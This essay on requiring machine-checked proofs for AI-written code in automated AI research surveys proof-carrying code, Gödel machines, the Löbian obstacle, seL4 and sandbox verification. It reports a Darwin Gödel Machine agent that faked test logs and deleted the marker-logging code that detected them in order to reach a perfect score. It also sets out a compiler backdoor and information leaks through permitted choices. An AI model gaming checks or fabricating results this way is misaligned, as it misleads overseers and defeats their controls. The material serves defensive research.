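# Requiring machine-checked proofs for AI-written code in automated AI research

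## AI-run AI research and what a machine-checked proof shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise written statement of what it must do. For decades it was a specialist field. AI companies have a new reason to consider it, because AI systems write most of the code at some leading laboratories, including code that helps build the next AI systems. A proof requirement would allow such code only if it came with a machine-checked proof, which is detailed enough for another program to verify every step. The broadest version covers all AI-written code, while a narrower one covers only the code that confines AI agents and measures their work. Critics of both versions would put the effort elsewhere, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers produced by training, not code that someone writes.

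The concern behind the rule is recursive improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

### From an idea to an adopted change

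In an automated AI research pipeline, AI agents propose, code, run and judge experiments meant to produce better AI systems. An agent here is a model that works in a loop, using tools and looking at the results until it finishes a task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks, but a single change passes through a shorter sequence of steps.

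Suppose an agent proposes a less compute-intensive form of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word of a text to others. This is only an idea so far, and agents can already produce some research ideas. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They devised and ran every experiment, and recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

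The agent then writes the experiment code by editing the model's definition and adding scripts that train the old and new versions side by side. Mistakes in this code may not cause an error. For example, a script that gives the new version a few thousand extra training steps will run normally, but the comparison will be worthless.

New attention code probably needs a new GPU kernel, a short program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. A compiler turns the kernel and the code around it into machine instructions and rearranges the work for speed. In a test that resembles this stage, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that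 the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The correctness checks matter just as much, because a speedup that breaks something they miss would still count.

Next, programs prepare the data. They gather text, discard duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They should also remove any questions that will later be used to test the model.

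During the training run, many processors feed this data through the model while an optimiser, a rule for adjusting the weights, gradually changes them to reduce the model's errors. Agents help to keep such runs going. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. The company estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. The training run produces a file of learned weights, which a programmer can't read and reason about line by line, as they could in principle with the output of every earlier step.

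Evaluation code then gives the trained model a series of tasks and scores its answers against those of the old version. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that every kind of self-improvement they covered depends on the reliability of the evaluation signal, because "better" means whatever the evaluator rewards. They rank signals by strength, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom.

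The last step is deciding whether to adopt the change and build it into a main training run, and people still make that decision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Chen and colleagues call a loop "closed" when a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. They found that nearly all published work falls short of this, because a person still audits the outcome even though the scoring is automatic.

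All these steps take place within another body of code, the scaffold, which consists of the tools, prompts, tests and division of tasks that a model works with. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent may keep extending its abilities by rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay frozen. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. If they are right, some recursive improvement happens through changes to ordinary code, which a proof requirement could at least cover.

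### How much of this code AI writes

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's own essay, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

According to a footnote in the essay, the 80% refers to lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a looser estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The looser estimate is arguably more relevant to a rule about research pipelines, because much of an experiment consists of scripts that never reach production. A rule that applied only when code is merged to production would miss them.

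Other laboratories publish less comparable numbers. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code as of April, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. The figure covers the whole company, not just its AI research. Human developers review the code after AI generates it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's September account measures effort rather than share of code. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

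None of these figures measures how much of the research AI does. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports a much lower number for the work as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic attributed a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude but did not believe that AI had yet doubled the speed of its research.

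Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human code review is a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that formal verification could help. Careful review by hand uses up much of the time that AI saves, he writes, but people would not need to look at code that an AI had proved correct. Whether that is true depends on what "proved correct" means.

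### A proof about one small function

Take a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A pipeline might use one to pick the best score from a batch of experiments. In Python it could look like this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for x in numbers[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must or must not do. For this function it has two conditions. Given a non-empty list $L$ of integers, the result $r$ must satisfy

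$$r \in L \quad \text{and} \quad x \le r \ \text{ for every } x \in L.$$

In words, the result is in the list and no element exceeds it. Exactly one value meets both conditions. If $r$ and $s$ both met them, each would be in the list, so neither could exceed the other and they would be equal.

A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Given 3, 7 and 2, the function should return 7. A careless version that starts with `best = 0` and then loops over the whole list passes this test, as well as every other test in which the list contains a number that is zero or greater. Given −5 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. The mistake could easily matter in AI research, where a common score for language models, the logarithm of a probability, is never positive. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, compares a unit test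 to an experiment because a pass establishes correct behaviour only for the conditions checked, and some untried input may still fail.

A proof covers every input at once. For the correct version, it rests on a claim that stays true throughout the loop, called an invariant. Here the invariant is that after the function has looked at the first $k$ numbers, `best` is one of them and none of them exceeds it. This is true for $k = 1$ because `best` is the first number. Suppose it holds for some $k$, and the next number is $x$. If $x$ is greater than `best`, the function stores $x$ in `best`, and $x$ exceeds everything before it. If not, `best` stays the same. The invariant holds in both cases. Once the function has looked at the whole list, the invariant is the same as the specification. The proof fails for the careless version at $k = 1$, because if the first number is negative, `best` is still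 0, which is not one of the numbers looked at.

A proof checker is the small program that accepts or rejects such an argument, step by step. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, however persuasive it sounds, so formal proof suits authors that nobody fully trusts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who drafted their paper with AI help, used Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, to check the algebra. They had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent, and the formal work exposed a counterexample. They note that Lean could not check their modelling assumptions, on which the paper's conclusions depend.

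The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proved result to hold when the code runs: the checker, the model of the machine and the stated assumptions. The proof above assumes that the list holds integers. Code for neural networks mostly uses floating-point numbers, and the proof, though still valid, doesn't apply to them. Floating-point numbers include a special value called "not a number", which can appear when a calculation has no valid result. Any test of whether another number is greater than this value is false, so if it comes first in the list, the function returns it regardless of what follows.

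A proof also covers only what its specification states. Without the condition that the result must be in the list, a function that always returned a value larger than any in the list would pass. Even the full specification doesn't cover how long the function takes or whether it sends a copy of the list to another computer. And if the list holds experiment scores, the proof guarantees that the function picks the highest one, but not that the scores mean anything. So Kleppmann's suggestion that people could skip reading the code holds only if someone reads the specification very carefully.

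Two families of tools produce these proofs. With an automated verifier, such as the Dafny and Verus systems that Willison (2025) mentions, the author annotates the code with its specification and usually with hints such as the loop invariant above. The tool turns these into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a proof. In a proof assistant, the author writes out the argument, often with some automation, and a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, names Rocq, Isabelle and Lean among the established tools. Automated verifiers generally require less writing, but the solver may fail to prove a true statement, and users normally have to trust both the solver and the translation into logic. Proof assistants can handle richer mathematics and leave less software to trust, but their proofs are longer.

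### What the rule could cover and how it could reduce risk

If a proof requirement applied to all AI-written code, someone would have to specify what "correct" means for every script, kernel and data filter, including throwaway code that an agent runs once.

The proof requirement could apply only to selected components, such as the code that isolates agents from other computers, controls their access to files and scores their experiments. Most research code would still enter the pipeline without proofs, as it does now, and the proved components would limit the damage that code could do.

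Or it could require proof of one safety property across the whole pipeline, for example that no experiment can alter the answers used to grade it. This requires proving less about each component. The function above would need a proof only that it cannot write to the grading files, not that it returns the largest number. But the property has to hold everywhere, including where one program passes work to another, and a single route to those files that the proof doesn't cover would break the guarantee.

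Whatever its scope, the rule could reduce risk by rejecting code that has no proof. If an agent writes a change that opens a path out of its isolated environment, and the specification forbids such paths, no valid proof exists and the rule rejects the change. This benefit depends on the specification and the trusted base, and would remain even if proofs took no resources to produce.

The rule could also reduce risk by slowing the loop, giving people more time to study each system before it helps build its successor. This benefit hardly depends on what the proofs show, since a month spent proving harmless functions correct causes as much delay as a month spent proving isolation. The benefit shrinks as AI systems get faster at writing proofs. If proofs replaced the human review that Anthropic describes as a bottleneck, code might even enter the pipeline sooner than it does today.

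## The case for requiring proofs of everything AI writes

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can accept code from an AI system they have no reason to trust. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) compares finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the search is hard but anyone can recognise the needle. He writes that a working checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

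Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, applies the point to AI-written software in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura wants a core program of a few thousand lines to check every proof, and independent versions in other languages to cross-check the results. False proofs would then be rejected even if everything else, including the AI, were faulty or hostile. A fixed set of tests doesn't give this protection, because an author who can study the tests can write code that passes them and fails elsewhere. The essay's example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile programs as large as Linux, but it contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite.

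De Moura wants to rebuild critical software with proofs and doesn't propose a rule for AI laboratories. Still, the essay gives a good reason to cover all code and not only the parts that look dangerous, because it points out that proofs about separate components can be combined. A proof about a training script may assume that the data loader never returns an empty batch. If the loader comes with a proof of that, the guarantee covers both programs, but otherwise the script's guarantee depends on unproved code. A universal rule also spares people from deciding in advance which code matters. If some code were exempt, an AI system could put harmful behaviour there.

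The obvious difficulty is that somebody has to write all those specifications. As a shortcut for some of them, De Moura suggests using a slow but plainly correct program as the specification, having the AI write a fast version, and requiring a proof that the two are equivalent. In one early success, Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under about a gigabyte. This guarantee covers real software, but it is far from a full specification of zlib, because a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

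### Proof-carrying code

Designers of operating systems faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. Some programs run faster inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, but a faulty or malicious program there can damage everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and run an outside program only if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed the policy. They called such a program proof-carrying code.

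A year later, Necula described the method in detail in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient of the code publishes a policy that states which operations the code may perform and under what conditions, what will be true when the code starts, and what must be true when it finishes. A simple procedure works through the code instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula. If the formula has a proof, the code obeys the policy. The supplier has to find that proof, which may be hard. The recipient recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof matches it.

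Tampering with the code normally changes the formula to be proved, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature is weaker because it only identifies who produced the code, and Necula points out that trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The recipient also has to check the proof only once, and can then run the code any number of times without further safety checks.

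Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only valid memory addresses and to leave an integer in the result register if it finishes. That integer doesn't have to be the sum, so a routine that immediately returned zero would pass. Proof-carrying code began as a way to show that untrusted code does no specified harm, which is much less than showing that it works. Anyone who wants proofs of everything AI writes has to say which of the two the proofs should show.

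Even when a policy is narrow, the recipient has to trust its rules. In Necula's example, the rules about types of data were part of the policy, so a mistake in them could let unsafe code through. Appel and Felty (1999) showed how a supplier could prove such rules as lemmas in a more general logic, so that the recipient no longer had to trust them.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied proof to a program that changes itself. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, its environment and a utility function $u$, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but first it must prove a "target theorem"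 of this form:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\ Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\ Env(t_1)]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the state of the machine at time $t_1$ and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of its environment. The switchbit is a single bit that the machine sets to 1 to hand control to the new program, and the symbol $\oplus$ means "with that bit set as shown". In words, switching to the new program now must have higher utility than continuing to run the old one. Continuing includes searching for better rewrites, so the theorem compares the new program with everything the search might still find. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal in this sense.

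Consistency is a weak condition, though. If an axiom about the environment is consistent with the others but false, the machine can prove that a useless rewrite is useful. The axioms also have to cover a great deal, because the target theorem concerns future reward, whereas Necula's proofs concern what a routine does to memory. For the more efficient form of attention described earlier, a Gödel machine would need axioms from which it could derive how well models trained with it would perform, and nobody has such axioms.

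Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. A proof requirement would likewise reject some harmless code because no one finds a proof for it. Impossibility theorems about proof therefore limit how much code the requirement lets through, but they don't weaken the guarantee for the code that passes.

### Replacing networks with proved programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed using proof-carrying code to control AI far more capable than people. AI systems would discover new algorithms and write them as programs with proofs. People, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specifications, and no AI would write the proof checker. Powerful processors and operating systems would run only programs with a proof that they met a standard suited to their risk. Someone who stole a dangerous program, or downloaded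 an openly available one, would then be unable to run it on a powerful computer.

A large neural network would probably fail such a test, since its inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They argue that networks are very good at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. Either the network writes out what it has learned as code, or another AI system examines its weights and recovers the algorithm.

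Tegmark's 2025 talk centres the proposal on this extraction. If a leading researcher worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than send the researcher along to steer. Tegmark adds that cats can't write code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence.

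If the conjecture is true, it answers the objection that a model's behaviour comes from its weights. But the talk supports it only with the comparison to cats and people, and the fraction could grow and still leave out what makes the network useful. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a system may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, so the method might come too late. There is better evidence that AI can write the proofs. According to Tegmark, the success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny but only 27% in Lean. None of these tests involved extracting anything from a network. The plan also goes well beyond requiring proofs for code in the pipeline, because laboratories would have to stop deploying the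 networks that the pipeline exists to improve.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence, basing this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. By that theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it, and a capable adversary may find that situation. But the axioms may allow situations that the real machine never reaches. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists. A computer has finitely many states, so in principle a proof could go through them all, but it might be too long for anyone to write or check. Their other argument is better. Without explicit proofs, people have to judge safety from evidence, which a hostile system can fake. This is a strong reason to want proofs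 wherever people can get them, but it doesn't show that nothing else could work.

### A compiler that compiles itself

In 2026 Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified compilers, proposed compilers as a smaller problem on which people could study safe recursive improvement now. A compiler has an unusually clear specification: the program it produces must behave like the one it translates. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself, and if it is good at making programs faster, the result is a faster compiler.

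Write $B(P)$ for the behaviour of a program $P$, meaning the output it gives for each input, and $C(P)$ for the program that compiler $C$ produces from $P$. The compiler is correct if

$$B(C(P)) = B(P) \quad \text{for every program } P.$$

Suppose each compiler produces the next one by compiling itself, so that $C_{n+1} = C_n(C_n)$. The base step is a machine-checked proof that the first compiler, $C_0$, is correct. Now assume $C_n$ is correct. Substituting $C_n$ for $P$ in the definition gives $B(C_{n+1}) = B(C_n)$. The new compiler behaves exactly like the old one, and since correctness depends only on behaviour, the new one is correct too. By induction, every generation is correct, and nobody has to write a second proof. People have achieved verified self-compilation in practice, most prominently with the CakeML compiler.

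The same equation limits this kind of improvement. If every generation behaves exactly like the first, the thousandth compiler produces the same translations, only faster. Chlipala therefore wants a compiler that searches many possible translations in parallel, with a specification that accepts any translation that behaves correctly. A faster compiler could then examine more candidates in the same time and find better ones, and Chlipala expects proofs to speed up such searches too. But a new optimisation that an agent thinks up is new code and needs a new proof, and most improvement in AI research is of this kind.

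Chlipala takes the danger in self-compilation from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker edits a compiler so that whenever it compiles a particular program, such as a password checker, it adds a backdoor, a secret way in. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new version of itself. After compiling and installing this version, the attacker deletes the changes from the source. Inspecting the source code of either program then reveals nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the infected one still inserts the backdoor.

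A proof about the compiler's source code would not detect this backdoor, because the source is correct, so the base proof has to cover the executable that runs. No such proof exists for an infected executable, because it gives the password program a behaviour that the program's source lacks. If people prove only the source and build the first executable with an infected compiler, every later generation inherits the backdoor. The proof checker is also an executable that some compiler produced. This is a good reason to use the independent checkers that de Moura recommends, since an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

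Chlipala also warns about two traps in the specification. One is nondeterminism, where a specification allows several answers and the program may return any of them. Suppose an email server may list an employee's messages in any order. If the order depends on what is in the boss's inbox, the server could leak information while still meeting its specification. A compiler that serves many users could leak their confidential source code in the same way, through its choice among equally correct translations. Forbidding all choice would be a poor solution, because compilers need some freedom for people to invent new optimisations.

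Even a program whose answers are fully determined can leak information through side channels, the indirect effects of running it. The email server might always give the same list but take longer when the boss has more mail. If its designers also fix the total time, the timing of its memory writes may still vary, and another program on the same machine may be able to observe this.

Chlipala's proposed remedy is to define a menu of behaviours, each fully determined and safe, and let the system choose exactly one. The choice may surprise people, but they have already judged every option safe. One of Chlipala's recent projects uses a similar approach to prove that compilers introduce no timing leaks. It requires each run of the compiler to settle on one behaviour that depends only on information that needn't stay secret. Without this condition, the choice itself could leak secrets, because a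 free choice from a million options can carry about 20 bits of information. The menu also has to list the right behaviours. People can formally define "timing doesn't depend on the secret key", but nobody knows how to write the specification for Chlipala's more ambitious example, a menu on which every option respects human rights.

### The Löbian obstacle

Chlipala's induction works because each compiler does a fixed job. A successor that reasons for itself is harder to approve, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. Before building it, the agent needs to conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe.

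Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $\varphi$". The agent can establish that the successor will take an action $a$ only if $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$. To get from there to $\text{Safe}(a)$, it needs to prove

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a).$$

Löb's theorem limits when the agent can take this step. It states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. For example, let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". Then "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So the agent can take the step only for actions that it could have proved safe by itself. It would have to examine each of the successor's possible actions beforehand, which would leave little point in building a more capable successor.

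The agent could give its successor a weaker formal system, which $T$ may be able to prove sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and the series of successors must eventually end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this loss but have other drawbacks. One requires the agent to accept that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which mathematicians believe to be false. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a related model and found that simple approaches either block self-modification or allow faulty reasoning. With the faulty reasoning, an agent can put off an important task forever because it concludes at every step that a later version of itself will do it.

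Chlipala's reply is to fix one formal system, including its rules of proof and checking algorithm, before the first round of improvement. Every later program must come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so no generation has to design a new system or prove one consistent. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin makes a compatible proposal for programs that can inspect and modify themselves, which is to require a proof with every modification so that people can still prove things about the system as a whole.

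The reply works for a rule about code. People run the checker, and they accept the soundness of $T$ as part of the trusted base. The proofs only have to establish particular statements, such as "this program never writes to the grading files", and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. A generation could replace the checker with a faster one, as long as it proves that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject.

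The reply doesn't help an AI system that must approve a successor on its own authority, using only $T$, when the successor will act on proofs that no fixed checker examines. The system could not approve that successor, although people who already believe that $T$ is sound could. The reply also doesn't cover a generation that needs a stronger logic than $T$. These limits are serious for a theory of self-improving agents, but they matter much less for today's pipelines, where agents rarely decide anything by formal proof and people can keep control of the checker.

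### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The best-known attempt to build something like a Gödel machine dropped the requirement for proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For instance, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. So their system tries each change and measures the result.

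The system starts with a single coding agent, a simple scaffold around a language model whose weights never change. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version then attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, had risen from 20% to 50%. Two changes in that agent's line of descent temporarily lowered the score, so a rule that every change must bring an immediate improvement would have cut the line off.

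Later systems still rely on measurement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Zhang and colleagues prevented their agents from changing the archive and the selection rule, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to other systems in which the modification procedure can itself be modified.

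Sakana AI, which took part in the original project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent carried on as though its changes had passed. Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, the scaffold put special markers in the record. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use, and a scoring function lowered the agent's score.

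One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers in the record, the model had none to copy, so the scoring function found none. The edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the markers with a more structured format. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and they saw such cheating more often when they didn't hide it. They caught this case because the archive preserves every change for people to read.

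The episode is good evidence that benchmark results can't replace proofs. But requiring a proof that every real tool call records its markers would have blocked the edit, and that is far easier to prove than the Gödel machine's theorem. It concerns a few lines of ordinary code and requires no axioms about future reward, so the episode doesn't show that anyone needs the harder theorem. The easier proof would not have prevented the fake test logs, which came from the model's text and not from the scaffold's code.

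Proving everything would also have required a specification for each feature the agents added. One feature was an editing command that replaces a piece of text if it occurs exactly once in a file and otherwise returns an error. A programmer could specify that in a line or two. Another feature had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best. A proof could establish that the chosen attempt was one of the agent's attempts, but nobody knows how to specify formally that it was the best.

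## The case for requiring proofs only of isolation, access and evaluation code

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check by deleting the code that logged its tool use. The narrower proof requirement would protect such logging code, along with the programs that confine experiments, control their access, score them and decide what to adopt.

Isolation, access and evaluation code is better suited to proof than research code is. An experiment script may run once, while the program that isolates it may serve thousands of experiments before anyone changes it, so a proof about the isolation program gets far more use. A requirement such as "nothing leaves this machine" is also much easier to write formally than "this form of attention is better".

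The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the agents are like. The proof in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes the AI may return any action, so it still holds for a cleverer or more hostile model. Moon and Varshney compare a proved boundary to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. Training and monitoring, by contrast, rely on facts about a model's learned behaviour that nobody can currently prove.

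### Five programs to prove

The isolation layer runs each experiment in its own virtual machine or container. Its specification could require that an experiment, whatever code it runs, changes only its own memory and files, reads only its own data and the inputs people gave it, and sends data only to destinations on a fixed list.

A permission system decides whether an agent may open a file, start a job or call a tool. It should allow a request only if a rule grants it, and a prohibition should override any grant. An agent should not be able to gain a permission through any series of requests unless someone entitled to grant it has done so. Cedar is Amazon's language for writing access policies. Its developers modelled the policy engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that the model denies any request that no rule permits or that some rule forbids. Customers run a separate engine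 written in Rust, which the developers compare with the model on many randomly generated inputs. The proof therefore covers the model, and only testing links the model to the code customers run.

The specification for the store that holds a model's weights could require that only approved programs can read them, that nothing can alter a saved version, and that the store records every read. But weights have to leave the store before anyone can use them, so the machines that run the model must be inside the isolation boundary too. Even then, the proof wouldn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

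The specification for the scoring code should require each score to depend only on the submission, the correct answers and any fixed random seed. The submission must not be able to read the answers or alter the scorer or the recorded score, and the log must show the commands that really ran. If a language model does the marking, a proof can show that nothing tampers with its input or output, but not that its verdict is right. Such a proof also can't show that the tasks measure anything useful.

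Finally, the adoption gate decides which new version goes into use. It should accept a version only if it is bit-for-bit identical to the one the evaluators tested, every required test has a recorded pass, and enough named people have approved it. A missing result should count as a failure. Changes to the gate and to the other four programs also have to go through the gate, because otherwise an agent could replace a proved program with an unproved one.

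### What people have proved

The best-known proofs of isolation concern seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Its developers have proved that the C code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes and, in some configurations, that the machine code does too. They have also proved that the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learning information without authorisation (confidentiality).

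Confidentiality takes some care to state, because a program can learn a secret without ever opening a forbidden file. A standard approach is to compare two runs of the machine. Write $s \sim_A t$ if the states $s$ and $t$ look the same to program $A$, although they may differ in data that $A$ isn't allowed to see. In a simplified form that ignores authorised communication, the requirement is

$$s \sim_A t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{step}(s) \sim_A \text{step}(t),$$

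where $\text{step}(s)$ is the state that follows $s$. If two runs look the same to $A$ now, they look the same after one step, and therefore after two, and so on. Nothing $A$ observes can then depend on the hidden data.

These theorems apply only to a suitably configured system. For integrity, isolated programs must have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between the separate domains of one of the kernel's schedulers, not between arbitrary threads, and its proof doesn't cover timing channels. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the trusted base includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that any device with direct access to memory behaves properly.

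That last assumption is a serious one for AI research because GPUs and fast network cards access memory directly. The multicore version of seL4 also remains unverified. A laboratory therefore couldn't rely on seL4's proofs if it installed the kernel on its training machines. seL4 is better suited to a small machine that holds grading answers or records approvals.

Within those limits, the record is very good. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use since it completed the functional correctness proof in 2009, no functional correctness defects have been found in the verified code. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The project is describing its own work, but the contrast is informative because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel. The proofs now also cover newer processors. In *seL4 security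 proofs now complete on AArch64*, the project announces that the company Proofcraft has proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, adding to existing proofs of functional correctness and integrity.

Cloud providers face much the same problem as AI laboratories because they run untrusted code on shared machines. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon engineer Ali Saidi describes a solution close to the selective approach. Amazon moved all access to customers' data into one small component of its hypervisor, the program that divides a computer into virtual machines, and made the other components go through a restricted interface. It then applied formal verification to the small component. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the Amazon team's announcement to researchers, describes a confidentiality proof of the two-run kind, with exceptions for information that a virtual machine may release.

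Saidi writes that the verification so far covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. The component runs on Amazon's general-purpose Graviton5 processors, so these proofs don't settle how to isolate work on a large GPU cluster.

Moon and Varshney worked one level higher, on the software through which an agent acts. They used PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, and gave the agent four kinds of action. They proved that the framework lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The proof compares the framework with a simple abstract model that satisfies these limits. The two start in matching states, and every step of the framework matches a permitted step of the model. By induction, the framework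 stays within the limits for every sequence of actions the AI could choose.

Research agents usually need much more freedom than this. An agent with a command line can do almost anything through the single action "run this program", and Moon and Varshney accept that if an agent has a general shell, the guarantee is only as strong as the shell. The isolation layer underneath then has to contain the agent, and in their design that layer is an ordinary unproved sandbox. Their method looks most useful for agents with narrow jobs, such as passing results to a scorer. For an agent that writes and runs its own code, proofs like those for seL4 and Nitro matter more.

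### How much code selective proof could cover

Much of the argument for selective proof comes from computer security. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal verification company Galois, argues that AI now finds flaws too quickly for defenders to rely on patching. Galois wants proofs of critical components such as memory isolation and access control, and plans to include AI infrastructure. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is right that defenders are at a disadvantage, because they have to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one that works.

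*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts numbers on what is feasible. From limited data, it estimates that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the code. Taking seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years as the reference, a program of $n$ lines would need about

$$20 \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years.}$$

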